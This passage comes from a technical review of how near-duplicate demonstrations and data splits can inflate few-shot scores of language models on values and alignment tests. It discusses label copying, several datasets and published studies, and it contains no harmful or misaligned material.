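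Similar losses appeared on other tasks. The researchers added irrelevant numbers to the demonstrations for a set of harder arithmetic problems, leaving the worked solutions unchanged. Llama 2 7B's accuracy dropped from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the 13B and 70B versions held steady. On the hardest logic puzzles, adding distracting facts and shuffling the premises lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by about 6 points.

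These results make the lookup share harder to interpret. It compares scores before and after a researcher replaces the siblings in each prompt, and a drop in accuracy is usually taken to mean that the model had relied on the siblings. But the replacements could cause some of the drop, because even correct ones may push the model towards a wrong answer. Testing several random sets of replacements would show how much the result depends on which ones are used.

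### How a model might copy

The leading explanation of copying involves induction heads, which are a type of attention head. Attention heads let a model draw on earlier words when it predicts the next one. An induction head finds an earlier passage that matches the current text and raises the probability of whatever followed it. For example, a demonstration might give the story about Lena and the neglected plants, followed by "Verdict: wrong". If the probe repeats the story and ends in "Verdict:", an induction head can match the two passages and make "wrong" more likely. A reworded story would need a looser match, based on meaning as well as words.

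Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that disabling induction heads removed most of a model's in-context learning. Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, mention another common argument, that the heads emerge during training just as the model's prediction error drops sharply. They ask whether this is enough to show that copying is the basis of all in-context learning. The timing alone can't settle the question, since a model may acquire several abilities at once.

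Ming Liu examined the internal activity of two small models as they gave the wrong answer "cat". In Llama-3.2-1B, the middle layers represented the right answer nearly every time, but later layers overrode it. In Pythia-1B, Liu ran the same probe twice, once with balanced labels and once with only "cat" labels, and copied the attention activity of three layers from the first run into the second. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, almost the 0.443 of the balanced run. This is good evidence that the labels affect the answer through attention in those layers.

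The evidence for induction heads in the simple sense is weaker. Disabling the heads most closely linked to the effect didn't reduce it, so other parts of the model can apparently produce it too. When the demonstrations mixed five nonsense labels ("foo", "bar" and so on), four models put 42% to 67% of the probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Because there was no single label to copy, Ming Liu argues that the models retrieve a whole set of labels and choose among them.

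Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, tried to stop models from copying labels in the prompt. They asked models to count the vowels in a word, with prompts such as "New York → 2, Lyon → 1, Florida →". The right answer is 3, and they counted a wrong answer as a copying error if it was one of the prompt's labels, here 1 or 2. They estimated how much each neuron in a layer shifted probability from the right answer to those labels, then set the weights of the neurons that did this most to zero. They removed between 1% and 10% of the layer's neurons, choosing the share that worked best on other vowel-counting prompts.

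The change helped on tasks unrelated to vowels. With one demonstration, GPT-2 Small's accuracy at giving antonyms rose from 6% to 19%, compared with 8% when the researchers removed the same number of neurons at random. OPT-350M's accuracy at capitalizing letters rose from 24% to 51%, compared with 23% after random removal. The gains were often much smaller than these, and some scores fell by a few points. Most of the models had fewer than 3 billion parameters, though the method also improved Llama 2 and Llama 3 on film reviews.

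The study's definition of a copying error works for vowel counts because the correct answer is missing from the prompt, but it would not work for most values tests. If the only labels are "right" and "wrong" and both appear among the demonstrations, every mistake repeats a label from the prompt, whatever caused it. Neither this study nor Ming Liu's was designed to test whether a model copied a label from a near-duplicate of the probe, so the claim that induction heads cause that kind of copying rests partly on analogy.

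### Other ways demonstrations can raise a score

Some of the benefit of demonstrations probably doesn't come from copying. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* that a model without demonstrations represents a question in a way that would suit many tasks, and so gives arbitrary answers. They propose that demonstrations help by removing the information that the intended task doesn't need. If so, a model could gain a lot from examples that don't resemble the probe at all.

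Demonstrations can also help a model recall its training data. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, gave GPT-4 the first part of items from well-known datasets and asked it to complete them. It reproduced 11% to 16.5% of the items exactly or nearly exactly without demonstrations, and 18% to 63.5% with 25 or 50 other items from the same dataset in the prompt. The text of the demonstrations affected recall much more than their labels did.

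If a values dataset was in the training data, demonstrations from it may help the model remember the answers to the probes. Subtracting the zero-shot score would then count the improvement from memory as alignment gain, which weakens the argument that the subtraction cancels the effect of contamination. Replacing siblings with other items from the same dataset wouldn't prevent this, because the demonstrations in Golchin and colleagues' experiment were already different items from the ones GPT-4 had to complete.

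### Larger models and questions about values

Qiu and colleagues tested models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models were usually harder to mislead. With 32 edited reviews in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B still scored between 99% and 100% on the original reviews. Llama 2 70B, an older model, fell to 87.6%.

The results on edited reviews don't show that larger models copy less, because those reviews had correct labels and a model that understood them had no reason to change its answer. When the prompt contained a wrongly labelled copy of the probe, a model could only answer correctly by ignoring that label. In that test, the 20-billion-parameter model followed the wrong label more often than the 6-billion-parameter one. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but Jerry Wei and colleagues reported in 2023 that larger models are better at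 learning an unfamiliar labelling rule from the prompt. A model with that ability may give more weight to an unexpected label.

Copying could be more common in values tests than in reviews. A review usually contains its own answer, and the models in Lyu and colleagues' experiment still often repeated a wrong label when the text contradicted it. A story about a nurse who reports a colleague doesn't show what a particular group thinks of her, so a model might rely heavily on the group's verdict on a similar story, which would often be sensible. But siblings are rarely word-for-word copies, and a model may not treat a story with new names or higher stakes as the same case. The rates of 74% and 82% for wrongly labelled reviews could therefore be too high or too low for siblings in a values test.

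## Experiments that add related labelled examples to the prompt

Nobody appears to have run a values test both with and without siblings in the demonstration pool. Amini and colleagues made that comparison for conversations, which is the closest direct measurement so far. A study of political texts provides a second direct measurement.

### Predicting the next move in a conversation

In this task, a model reads five utterances from a conversation and predicts what type of move comes next. Amini and colleagues used three public collections. SGD contains dialogues in which a user asks an automated assistant for help, and it has 13 types of move. STAR contains dialogues between two crowdworkers, one playing the assistant and the other the user, and it has 161 types. AMI contains recorded meetings and has 15 types.

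Every probe except the first in a conversation has a neighbour, the previous labelled item from the same conversation. The two usually share three of their five utterances in SGD and four in AMI.

Suppose an assistant taking a restaurant booking asks what time the customer wants, asks how many people are coming, and then confirms the table. The neighbour's label is "request" whether the probe is the second question or the confirmation, but that label is correct only for the question. Neighbours share the probe's label in 23.2% of cases in AMI, 13.5% in SGD and 9.9% in STAR, so a model that always copied the neighbour's label would usually be wrong.

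For the main test, the researchers drew 750 probes each from SGD and AMI. In each set, 300 had a neighbour with the same label and 450 had a neighbour with a different one. They gave the models every probe with demonstrations from each of two pools. The filtered pool contained only items from other conversations. For AMI, it also left out other meetings in the same series, so that no participant appeared in both the probe and the pool. The exposed pool added the earlier items from the probe's conversation. From each pool, a retriever based on word overlap picked the four items most similar to the probe.

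The researchers tested two open models with about 7 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. They then repeated the test with 750 new probes per collection.

### Gains and losses depend on the neighbour's label

Amini and colleagues measured how much exposure changed the log probability that the model gave to the correct label. The changes are in nats, and a gain of 1 nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7. The table combines both sets of probes, with 95% intervals in brackets. For the last column, the researchers weighted the two kinds of probe by how common they are in the collection.

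| Collection and model | Same label as neighbour (nats) | Different label (nats) | Overall accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, Qwen | +0.46 [0.08, 0.85] | −0.63 [−0.98, −0.29] | −1.1 [−3.3, 1.1] |
| SGD, Mistral | +0.55 [0.25, 0.86] | −0.76 [−1.02, −0.51] | −3.8 [−6.2, −1.3] |
| AMI, Qwen | +2.58 [2.17, 3.01] | −0.55 [−0.93, −0.13] | +3.6 [1.7, 5.5] |
| AMI, Mistral | +2.40 [1.99, 2.79] | −0.86 [−1.15, −0.57] | +2.0 [0.4, 3.5] |

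Exposure helped when the labels matched and hurt when they differed. For Qwen on AMI, the average gain is equivalent to about a 13-fold increase in the probability of the correct label, and the average loss is equivalent to a decrease of about 40%. Both effects had the same direction in all eight runs (two models, two collections, two sets of probes), although four of the 16 intervals included zero. In a smaller test on STAR, Qwen gained 1.38 nats when the labels matched and showed no detectable loss when they didn't.

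Overall accuracy changed little across the eight runs, ranging from a loss of 5 percentage points to a gain of 4. On AMI, this was partly because gains and losses cancelled out, as the weighted sum for mixed labels predicts. On SGD, exposure changed the probabilities that Qwen assigned but made no clear difference to its accuracy on either kind of probe. Mistral's losses on SGD outweighed its small gains.

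Copying is easiest to see when the neighbour's label is wrong. On these probes in AMI, exposure raised the rate at which Qwen gave the neighbour's label from 10.2% to 33.6%, and raised Mistral's rate from 12.4% to 35.3%. The second set of probes gave similar results. With no demonstrations (zero-shot), the models gave the neighbour's label 15% to 24% of the time. On SGD, the rate rose by less than 5 points and stayed below the zero-shot rate.

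For the second set of AMI probes, the researchers kept the same-conversation demonstrations but gave them incorrect labels, to check that the models were following the label. Qwen's rate of repeating the neighbour's true label dropped from 38.0% to 17.1%, and Mistral's from 37.1% to 16.0%. Overall accuracy on AMI showed a modest improvement but did not reveal a large increase in copied mistakes.

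### Checking that the neighbour's label is responsible

A neighbour could help for reasons unrelated to its label. For instance, it comes from the same conversation as the probe, so it has the same topic and speakers. Amini and colleagues ran their most careful controls on a simple classifier that learns from word counts, which they could retrain many times while randomising whether a probe's neighbour was in the training data. They kept the size of the training set constant and its mix of labels nearly constant.

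The classifier showed the same pattern as the language models. On AMI, including the neighbour in the training data raised the score by 0.22 nats [0.19, 0.26] when the labels matched and lowered it by 0.07 [0.07, 0.08] when they differed. The effects had the same signs on SGD and STAR.

They then ran three controls:

- **Placebo.** They tested the effect of an earlier item from the same conversation that shared no text with the probe. It made no detectable difference on probes whose neighbour had the same label. On AMI probes whose neighbour had a different label, it lowered the score by 0.01 nats.
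- **Purge.** They removed the items immediately before and after the probe from the training data. This eliminated 84% to 93% of the gain on probes with a matching neighbour, while removing the same number of other items eliminated almost none of it.
- **Label permutation.** They shuffled the labels among the items from each conversation. The gain disappeared on SGD and AMI. About a quarter of it remained on STAR, where the assistant's stock phrases meant that a shuffled label was often still the right one.

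Together these results are strong evidence that the word-count classifier gained from the adjacent item's label. Siblings in the data make copying possible, but the size of the effect depends on the system. RoBERTa, a small language model trained on the task, showed no detectable effect from the adjacent item. A classifier that answers by looking up the nearest training items showed a far larger effect on SGD than the word-count classifier did (+0.20 against +0.03 on a ranking score from 0 to 1).

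The classifier also made it possible to check the simpler method, which compares exposed with unexposed probes after a row-level split. On AMI probes with a matching neighbour, this method gave an effect of 0.22 nats, the same as the controlled experiment. On STAR it gave 0.09 nats, compared with 0.13 in the controlled experiment. The method worked fairly well here because exposure was random.

For the language models, the neighbour's text mattered as well as its label. The researchers added the neighbour to the prompt without its label and compared its effect with that of an unlabelled item from another conversation. When the labels matched, the neighbour's text alone raised the score by 0.43 to 1.14 nats more than the other text did. On AMI, adding the correct label then raised the score by a further 2.00 nats for Qwen and 1.61 for Mistral. On SGD, it made no clear difference for Qwen and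 lowered Mistral's score by 0.54. The comparison text was much less similar to the probe, so the benefit could come from similarity rather than the shared conversation.

### Retrieval rates and the cost of filtering

How often these effects can occur depends largely on the retriever. In the first set, the word-overlap retriever found the neighbour for 97.6% of SGD probes and 99.3% of AMI probes, and usually ranked it closest. A neural encoder found it for 43.2% and 83.9%. Amini and colleagues didn't run the language models with the encoder's choices, so the gains and losses they measured apply to a retriever that almost always finds the neighbour. The effects on SGD would probably be smaller with the encoder.

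Filtering out the probe's own conversation could also have a downside, since it removes the most similar examples. The accuracies below are for the first set of probes.

| Collection and model | No demonstrations | Four random | Filtered pool | Exposed pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, Qwen | 26.1% | 34.6% | 51.6% | 48.9% |
| SGD, Mistral | 23.4% | 29.4% | 47.4% | 44.7% |
| AMI, Qwen | 12.3% | 10.3% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
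| AMI, Mistral | 23.3% | 12.2% | 13.6% | 16.3% |

On SGD, the filter did not detectably reduce the models' scores. They still gained more than 20 points from retrieved examples, all of which came from other conversations. In the second set, Mistral scored 5 points higher with the filter than without it. The lookup share (the part of the gain that depends on siblings) is slightly negative for Qwen in the first set: (48.9 − 51.6) / (48.9 − 26.1), or −12%.

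On AMI, the filter lowered scores by 1 to 4 points, depending on the model and the set of probes. The lookup share for Qwen in the first set is 127% because the filtered demonstrations left it slightly below its zero-shot score. With every kind of demonstration, both models scored below the 23.2% they would have got by always repeating the previous label. Exposure raised their scores by moving them towards that crude rule, so losing the extra points reflects little loss of skill.

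A milder filter for AMI removed only the probe's own meeting and allowed other meetings with the same people. Amini and colleagues detected no difference between the two filters for Qwen, but they caution that this doesn't prove the filters are equivalent.

The study has important limits. The official splits of all three collections keep conversations separate, so the researchers had to create the exposure themselves. They reviewed 78 published studies of similar dialogue tasks. Four had split the data by individual items and 22 didn't make their method clear, but the researchers did not re-score any of them. They tested two small models with one prompt format and four demonstrations, and none of the data concerned values. Both models were poor at the AMI task, which may have made them more likely to copy.

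### Siblings that were already in the data

Some datasets already contain related items. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, had language models sort sentences from party manifestos into 49 policy categories. The prompt contained a codebook defining the categories and the eight labelled sentences most similar to the probe. In a sample prompt from the paper, all eight sentences mention Plaid Cymru, the Welsh party that the probe is about.

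The researchers then excluded examples taken from the same manifesto as the probe. Scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed and wrongly assigned labels. The last column gives the result of the lookup-share formula, using the codebook-only prompt's score as the zero-shot score.

| Model | Codebook only | Examples from other manifestos | Examples from any manifesto | Lookup share |
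|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.404 | 0.483 | 0.551 | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.485 | 0.524 | 0.570 | 54% |

About half of the gain from demonstrations depended on sentences from the same document. The shares were slightly lower, at 38% and 45%, on the development data that the researchers used to choose the number of examples. Compared with the dialogue study, this is better evidence that siblings can matter in ordinary use, because the exposure was already present and one of the models has 70 billion parameters.

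This result is weaker evidence of copying in particular. Sentences from the same manifesto share a party, a country and a style of writing, and a model could learn from any of these. Near-duplicates explain very little of the result, since F1 fell by only 0.002 for both models when Mishra and colleagues instead removed examples whose text was almost the same as the probe's. A filter for similar wording alone would therefore have missed most of the dependence on the source. Whether that dependence counts as leakage again depends on what the researcher claims. Using sentences from the same manifesto is fair if the researcher has labelled part of it by hand and wants a model to label the rest, but not if the researcher claims that the model can handle new manifestos.

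The labels of the retrieved sentences contained much of the answer. A vote among the eight labels, with no language model, achieved 75% of Mistral's gain on the manifestos. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, a vote among 20 labels achieved 93%. On development probes where all the retrieved manifesto labels agreed, the vote was right 93.8% of the time, compared with 83.1% for Mistral and 89.2% for Llama. The models did better than the vote when the labels disagreed.

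Mishra and colleagues also swapped two labels on the demonstrations without changing the text. On the manifestos, they swapped the labels for support for welfare and support for the environment. Without a codebook, Llama switched 71% of the answers it had given in those two categories, and Mistral switched 45%. With the original codebook in the prompt, the figures fell to 9% and 26%. The codebook helped much less on the Pakistani reports, where Llama still switched 79% of its answers after the labels "assassination" and "terrorism" were swapped. Because every affected demonstration had the same swap, the models may have inferred a new rule instead of copying any single neighbour. Still, the result shows that a larger model can respond strongly to labels in the prompt.

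Related labelled examples can also get into a prompt despite a filter meant to exclude them. Modenesi, Lin and colleagues (*Prompting is not enough*, 2026) tested models on 21 recordings of surgical consultations with the families of 19 children. Their few-shot prompts excluded labelled examples from the recording under test. But two children had two recordings each, and the researchers found that the prompts for three of the 21 recordings included an example from the same child's other recording.

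Modenesi and colleagues fixed this by excluding examples by child instead of by recording, and then found a subtler fault. They had trained a second model on the model's saved few-shot answers. Some of the prompts behind those answers contained labelled examples from the same child on whom they would later test the second model. They left the affected results out of their main findings and did not estimate how much difference the leaks had made.

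### What might carry over to tests of values

Nobody has tested whether these patterns hold for values. If they do, adding a reworded dilemma that gets the same verdict from a group should raise the score, as a neighbour with the same label does, while adding a variant whose changed details reverse the verdict should lower it, as a neighbour with a different label does.

Matching neighbours were a minority in the dialogue study, but nearly all siblings would match in a dataset made mostly of rewordings, so the balance between the two would probably be very different. The table of gains and losses gives a rough idea of the possible effect. For Qwen on SGD, the average change at the natural mix of labels is 0.135 × 0.46 − 0.865 × 0.63, a loss of 0.48 nats. If 90% of the neighbours had matched and nothing else had changed, the average would have been a gain of 0.35 nats. The break-even point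 is 58% matching labels on SGD and only 18% on AMI. The small changes in overall accuracy that Amini and colleagues found are therefore no reason to expect small changes in a values test.

The sizes of the gains and losses may not carry over either. In a conversation, a neighbouring example is labelled for a different move from the one the model has to predict. A reworded dilemma is the same question again, so its label is much better evidence and a model should rely on it more. But a model that already predicts most of a group's verdicts without related examples has less to gain from copying their labels than Qwen and Mistral had on AMI.

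Copied errors would be harder to spot with two possible verdicts than with AMI's 15 answers. When a probe and its sibling have opposite verdicts, any wrong answer on the probe matches the sibling's label, whether or not the model copied it. Only a rise in these errors compared with a run on the filtered pool would point to copying.

The manifesto results suggest that a written description of a group's values might make a model less dependent on the labels in its prompt, as the codebook sometimes did. They also suggest that siblings with little wording in common, such as several stories by one author or several answers from one respondent, could help a model the way sentences from one manifesto did.

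### Clues that only the labelled examples contain

A different fault can occur when the demonstrations include information that the probe lacks. Researchers at the software company SAP describe it in two papers with the same main title, *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning*, one by Upendra, Dorais and colleagues (2026) and a larger one by Upendra, Meyer and colleagues (2026). They tested systems that predict facts about database rows, such as the outcome of a clinical trial, after seeing other rows with the answers filled in. These systems are not language models.

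The researchers gave only the labelled rows extra columns derived from the correct answer. Some columns repeated the answer exactly, while others were noisy, incomplete or in code. A system could learn from the examples that these columns predict the answer, even though they were missing from the row it had to judge.

In the smaller study, three of these columns lowered the average F1 from 0.674 to 0.500 on two tasks about events, and from 0.501 to 0.435 on a task about clinical trials. Two tasks from an advertising database showed no change. The columns had little effect when they were in linked tables instead of the main one. On the event tasks, for example, F1 was 0.688 with the columns one link away and 0.691 with them two links away.

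Removing the columns automatically only partly worked. On the event tasks, the researchers' detection method found all three columns but also flagged 16 legitimate ones, and deleting everything it flagged restored F1 to only 0.589. On the clinical trial task, the method missed one of the three columns and the score didn't recover, but removing exactly those three restored it.

The larger study covered 13 tasks and five versions of the system. Adding three columns to the main table produced a median absolute change in F1 of between 0.02 and 0.11, depending on the version. With all 20 columns, the median was between 0.06 and 0.16. Scores didn't always fall. On the clinical trial task, adding three columns to the main table raised F1 for four of the five versions. Upendra and colleagues also gave the columns to the test rows, and scores rose sharply when the columns were in the main table. The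 systems could evidently use the information, so the problem was the mismatch between the examples and the test rows.

The fault often changed which version looked best. The researchers compared each of the four alternative versions with the standard one, with and without the added columns. Excluding ties, adding the columns reversed the order in 32 of 92 comparisons, and in 20 of those the two versions differed by more than 0.01 both before and after. On one clinical trial task, all four alternatives scored below the standard version on clean data and above it once the three main-table columns were present. All of these columns were artificial, and each task used a single selection of examples, so the counts don't show how common such reversals are in practice. There was a similar drop in a small test on a real sales database with no artificial columns, where average F1 over four tasks was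 0.362 without certain fields that were themselves prediction targets and 0.293 with them, mostly because of one task.

Unlike sibling exposure, this fault can occur even when the examples are unrelated to the probe. The misleading clue is in the format of the examples, so putting siblings on the same side of a split would not prevent it.

A values test could have the same problem. Suppose annotators added a sentence to each labelled story explaining the group's verdict, such as "Most people felt she had betrayed a friend", but the test stories have no such sentence. A model might learn to judge by the explanation and do worse on stories without one. The alignment gain would then understate what the model could learn from the stories and verdicts alone. Deleting the added sentences from the labelled stories would fix this.

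## How published few-shot studies of values separated examples from test items

How researchers divided their data determines whether near-duplicates of test items could have raised the score in a published values test. Four studies that put examples or other people's answers in the prompt each divided their data differently. Their descriptions show which near-duplicates could have reached a prompt, but not whether any did or how much they affected the score.

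### Several claims from one survey question

Mahbub and colleagues tested how well models predict answers from 13 countries to 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions. They left out questions with five-point scales, so each question can yield two or three true-or-false claims. In one of their examples, the question is whether women should have equal rights with men, and the claim is that most people from Brazil would answer "Should". A second claim could be that most would answer "Shouldn't".

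Mahbub and colleagues divided the items into four folds. Each fold in turn supplied the probes, and the other three supplied demonstrations about the same country. They describe the folds as "stratified by persona", where a persona is a country or a political party, so every fold has its share of items about Brazil. But the two claims about women's rights in Brazil could still be in different folds, and the researchers don't say whether they are. Their method appears to keep track of which answers belong to the same question, so keeping the claims together would have been easy. The code should show whether they did. George Washington University's repository lists a public code archive alongside Pei's thesis on the same method, *Internal Coherence Maximization for Unsupervised Persona-Conditioned Value Specification in Pluralistic Alignment* (2026).

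If the researchers assigned claims to the four folds at random, the demonstration pool would contain another claim about the same question for most probes. For a two-answer question, the opposite claim would be in one of the other three folds 75% of the time. For a three-answer question, at least one of the other two claims would be in those folds about 94% of the time (1 − 0.25²).

The label on an example claim that gives a different answer to the probe's question would be very informative, although with two possible answers the model has to reverse the label to benefit. With three equally likely answers, one "False" label raises the chance that the probe is true from a third to a half, and "False" labels on both other answers make it certain. If a model sometimes copied labels and sometimes reversed them, the losses and gains could partly cancel out.

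The number of demonstrations limits how much leakage could raise the score. If all 180 questions had two answers, there would be 360 claims per country, with 270 of them in the pool. Twenty random demonstrations would expose about 6% of the probes. Even if the model got all of those right by reversing the label, its score would rise by only about 2 points from the zero-shot 63.9%. The improvement over zero-shot that Mahbub and colleagues report with only a handful of examples probably had another cause.

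With all 270 claims in the prompt, exposure would be 75%, and a model that always reversed the sibling's label would score about 91%. The actual score with true survey labels was about 71%, so the model didn't do this consistently. But reversing the label on about a quarter of the exposed probes would be enough to account for the whole gain.

The same uncertainty applies to their other datasets, including OpinionQA, which uses the same kind of claim. In Persona-Tailoring, the model judges claims such as "Choice 1 > Choice 2" on behalf of a user who prefers, say, short factual replies, and the opposite claim swaps the two choices. In OvertonBench, the model writes its own answer to a political question after seeing answers that represent a group's views. The researchers used 30% of the items to find those examples and tested on the other 70%, again balancing the split by political group. Each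 question comes with answers from several language models, so a prompt might include another model's answer to the test question.

### Coherent labels and the copying explanation

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which labels demonstrations without human input. ICM starts with random labels, changes them step by step, and tends to keep changes that make each label easier for a language model to predict from all the others. The paper also uses a rule against contradictions, so that "A > B" and "B > A" can't both be labeled true.

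Mahbub and colleagues compared ICM labels with "accuracy-matched" labels, which they made by randomly changing ICM labels so that the share of correct labels stayed the same but the set became less coherent. The demonstrations themselves didn't change. The ICM labels for GlobalOpinionQA were about 81% correct, averaged over the 13 countries.

Suppose the model copied from siblings on 19% of the probes, answering each by reversing the label on the opposite claim, and answered the rest as it did zero-shot. The 19% is chosen to match the score with true labels, and the last column of the table gives the scores this model would get with the other labels.

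| Labels on the demonstrations | Labels correct | Actual score | Score predicted by reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | – | 63.9% | – |
| Random | about 50% | 61.4% | 61.2% |
| Accuracy-matched | about 81% | 67.0% | 67.2% |
| ICM | about 81% | 71.7% | 67.2% |
| True survey labels | 100% | 70.9% | 70.9% |

The prediction is close for random and accuracy-matched labels, but this is not evidence of leakage, because any process in which more accurate examples help more would give a similar pattern. The results are also noisy. The gain from true labels ranged from 4.0 to 10.3 points across the four folds.

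Reversal fails to predict the score with ICM labels. A sibling's ICM label is no more likely to be right than its accuracy-matched label, yet the model scored 4.7 points higher with the ICM set. (In their text, Mahbub and colleagues put this gap at roughly eight points and describe the accuracy-matched score as back at the zero-shot level. Their fold-by-fold results give the 67.0% in the table, which is about three points above zero-shot. The text also gives 71.2% for true labels.)

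Copying could still be involved if coherent labels made the model reverse the copied label more often. When a prompt contains both claims about a two-answer question, coherent labels should usually mark one true and the other false. If 19% of the labels were wrong at random, only about 69% of pairs would have opposite labels. A model might learn this pattern from the coherent prompt but not from the one with random errors.

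The score with true labels makes this unlikely. True labels follow the rule perfectly, so they should be even more useful to a model that reverses them. If the model had reversed often enough to reach 71.7% with ICM labels, it would have scored about 81% with true labels, but it scored 71%.

This argument is weaker for the five smaller models. On GlobalOpinionQA, ICM labels gave them only about half to two-thirds of the gain from true labels. We would expect this result if the models had used siblings' labels, but also if they had learned more from more accurate examples. Across all six models and four datasets, ICM labels beat accuracy-matched ones in 23 of 24 comparisons.

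Another explanation is that ICM labels match what the model already expects of a country, which may make the examples easier to use. ICM can't supply information that the model lacks. When *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* tested it on an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. An ICM label on another claim about the same question would therefore leak the model's guess about the survey, and only a true label would leak the survey's answer. Measuring how much either kind of leakage matters would require repeating the survey test with all claims about a question in the same fold.

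### Similar scenarios from a separate pool

Adams and colleagues had a lower risk of near-duplicate leakage because they split their data by scenario, treating a question and all its replies as one scenario. Their moral questions came from the 2,325 in the Moral Integrity Corpus that have at least two different chatbot replies. They chose 336 scenarios for testing and 296 others for the demonstration pool. They did the same with HelpSteer2, a collection of chatbot prompts with two replies each, using 500 scenarios for testing and 500 others for the pool. Splitting by reply could have put one reply to a question in the pool and another in the test set.

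The five scenarios retrieved for each probe had to include every possible score for the value in question, so the examples in a prompt could not all share one label.

A sample prompt from the paper shows how close a retrieved example might be to the probe. The probe question is whether it is better to break up with a partner amicably or to "burn all bridges". The example is from someone who wants to make her husband find friends by threatening to leave him. On a scale from 0 to 100 for care, the example's replies score 17 (threaten to break up) and 67 (have a serious talk). The answer shown for the probe gives 83 to the amicable break-up and 0 to burning bridges. The example illustrates what counts as caring but does not give away the answer, since a model that copied its scores in order would rank the probe's replies the wrong way round.

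Adams and colleagues tested their scoring method with and without examples. They also tested an alternative in which the model reads a description of the profile and picks a reply directly. The figures are the percentage of correct choices.

| Dataset and model | Scoring, no examples | Scoring, five examples | Direct choice, no examples | Direct choice, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral questions, Llama 3B | 53.2 | 55.1 | 50.1 | 49.4 |
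| Moral questions, Mistral 7B | 55.8 | 56.2 | 54.1 | 53.7 |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 3B | 54.4 | 55.2 | 51.1 | 48.5 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral 7B | 55.3 | 56.0 | 51.4 | 51.7 |

Examples raised the scoring method's results by 0.4 to 1.9 points. Their effect on direct choice ranged from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 0.3. The two methods aren't directly comparable here, because the scoring results are averaged over every possible profile and the direct-choice results over a sample of 50 or 60 profiles. Copying would be of little use for direct choice, since the letter of the correct reply in one scenario doesn't help predict the correct letter in another.

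The small gains suggest that similar examples don't help much once the same scenarios can't appear on both sides, but testing for leakage would still require a second run with siblings in the pool. It is unclear whether these models would have used a near-duplicate if they had seen one, since they scored only a few points above the 50% expected from guessing between two replies. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 68.4% on HelpSteer2 with examples, but the researchers didn't report its scoring results without them. The difference between these gains and the 7 points on GlobalOpinionQA can't be attributed to the stricter split, because the tasks, models and measures all differ.

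Some near-duplicates could still appear in both the examples and the test items. Two people on AskReddit may ask about the same dilemma in different words, and their questions would count as separate scenarios. The moral examples also include short explanations based on rules that human annotators wrote, such as "Be patient with your loved ones." Rules this general could apply to scenarios on both sides of the split.

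### Conversations divided at random

Open-ended conversations are harder to separate, because two people can raise the same issue in different words. Chen and colleagues built *Spica*, which ranks demonstrations partly by how much a group agrees about them. They used conversations from PRISM, a dataset in which people talked to language models, sometimes after being asked to discuss values or a controversial subject. The researchers randomly selected only from conversations that followed such a request, using 360 for retrieval, 150 for tuning the method and 75 for the final test.

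Chen and colleagues therefore split the data by individual conversation. They don't mention keeping conversations on the same topic or from the same participant on the same side of the split. They do remark that controversial conversations "end up covering similar points of contention", so a test prompt about abortion, for example, could easily have a counterpart among the 360.

What a model could learn about a test item from a matching example depends on the kind of label. The researchers discarded PRISM's original replies and generated five new types for each prompt: a refusal, a brief factual answer, a detailed factual answer, a range of perspectives and an opinion. They had 544 people rate how appropriate the replies were on a scale from 1 to 5. The raters came from four groups of Americans: religious Democrats, non-religious Democrats, religious Republicans and non-religious Republicans.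 A demonstration therefore shows the model what type of reply a group considers appropriate or inappropriate.

A conversation on the same topic as the probe reveals a lot if the group's preference depends on the topic, but it is no more useful than any other example if the group likes the same style of reply on every topic. There are some signs of the second pattern. Chen and colleagues suggest that the religious groups had more preferences that applied across many topics. For the non-religious groups, the tuned ranking formula sometimes ranked examples lower for being closer to the probe. Both observations come from data that the researchers used for tuning, and neither measures the effect of true near-duplicates.

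For the final test, 120 people rated replies on the same five-point scale without knowing which system had produced each one. The table shows how much higher or lower they rated GPT-4o's replies with demonstrations than its replies without any.

| Group | Demonstrations chosen by similarity | Demonstrations chosen by *Spica* |
|---|---|---|
| Religious Democrats | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Non-religious Democrats | +0.13 | +0.05 |
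| Religious Republicans | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Non-religious Republicans | −0.11 | +0.05 |

*Spica* improved the ratings by an average of 0.072 points across the four groups. No method was significantly better than the others across all groups. *Spica* beat similarity retrieval by 0.16 points in both Republican groups, but the difference was statistically significant only for non-religious Republicans (p = 0.044, against 0.051 for religious Republicans). The demonstrations made almost no difference with Llama 3 8B.

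Leakage can't have inflated these results by much, unless the demonstrations otherwise hurt performance and leakage offset the loss. Leakage is also unlikely to explain *Spica*'s advantage over similarity retrieval. Both methods drew on the same 360 conversations, and the one that chose examples by similarity alone was more likely to find a sibling of the test item.

When people rate the replies, a model also can't score a point just by repeating a label from the prompt, as it could on a survey question. It has to write a reply that people find appropriate. If it borrows a well-liked reply to a similar question, it may still give the group what it wants. That would be a fair success for an assistant meant to handle familiar controversies, but poor evidence that it can handle new ones.

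### Questions that recur in another survey

Different surveys often ask the same things, so test items can duplicate the examples even when the two come from different surveys. Seo, Yuan and Bu (2025), in *ValuesRAG*, took this two-survey approach with the World Values Survey, which has 97,221 respondents in the edition they used. They selected 259 questions about values, set 52 aside and had a language model write a one-paragraph summary of each respondent's answers to the other 207.

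The test respondents came from six other surveys, covering Europe, the United States, China, India, Latin America and Africa. For each test respondent, the system looked for World Values Survey respondents with similar age, country, education and other traits, and put the portraits of the three best matches in the prompt. The model then inferred how the test respondent would answer a question. The researchers reduced every answer to "agree" or "disagree" by splitting its scale at the midpoint.

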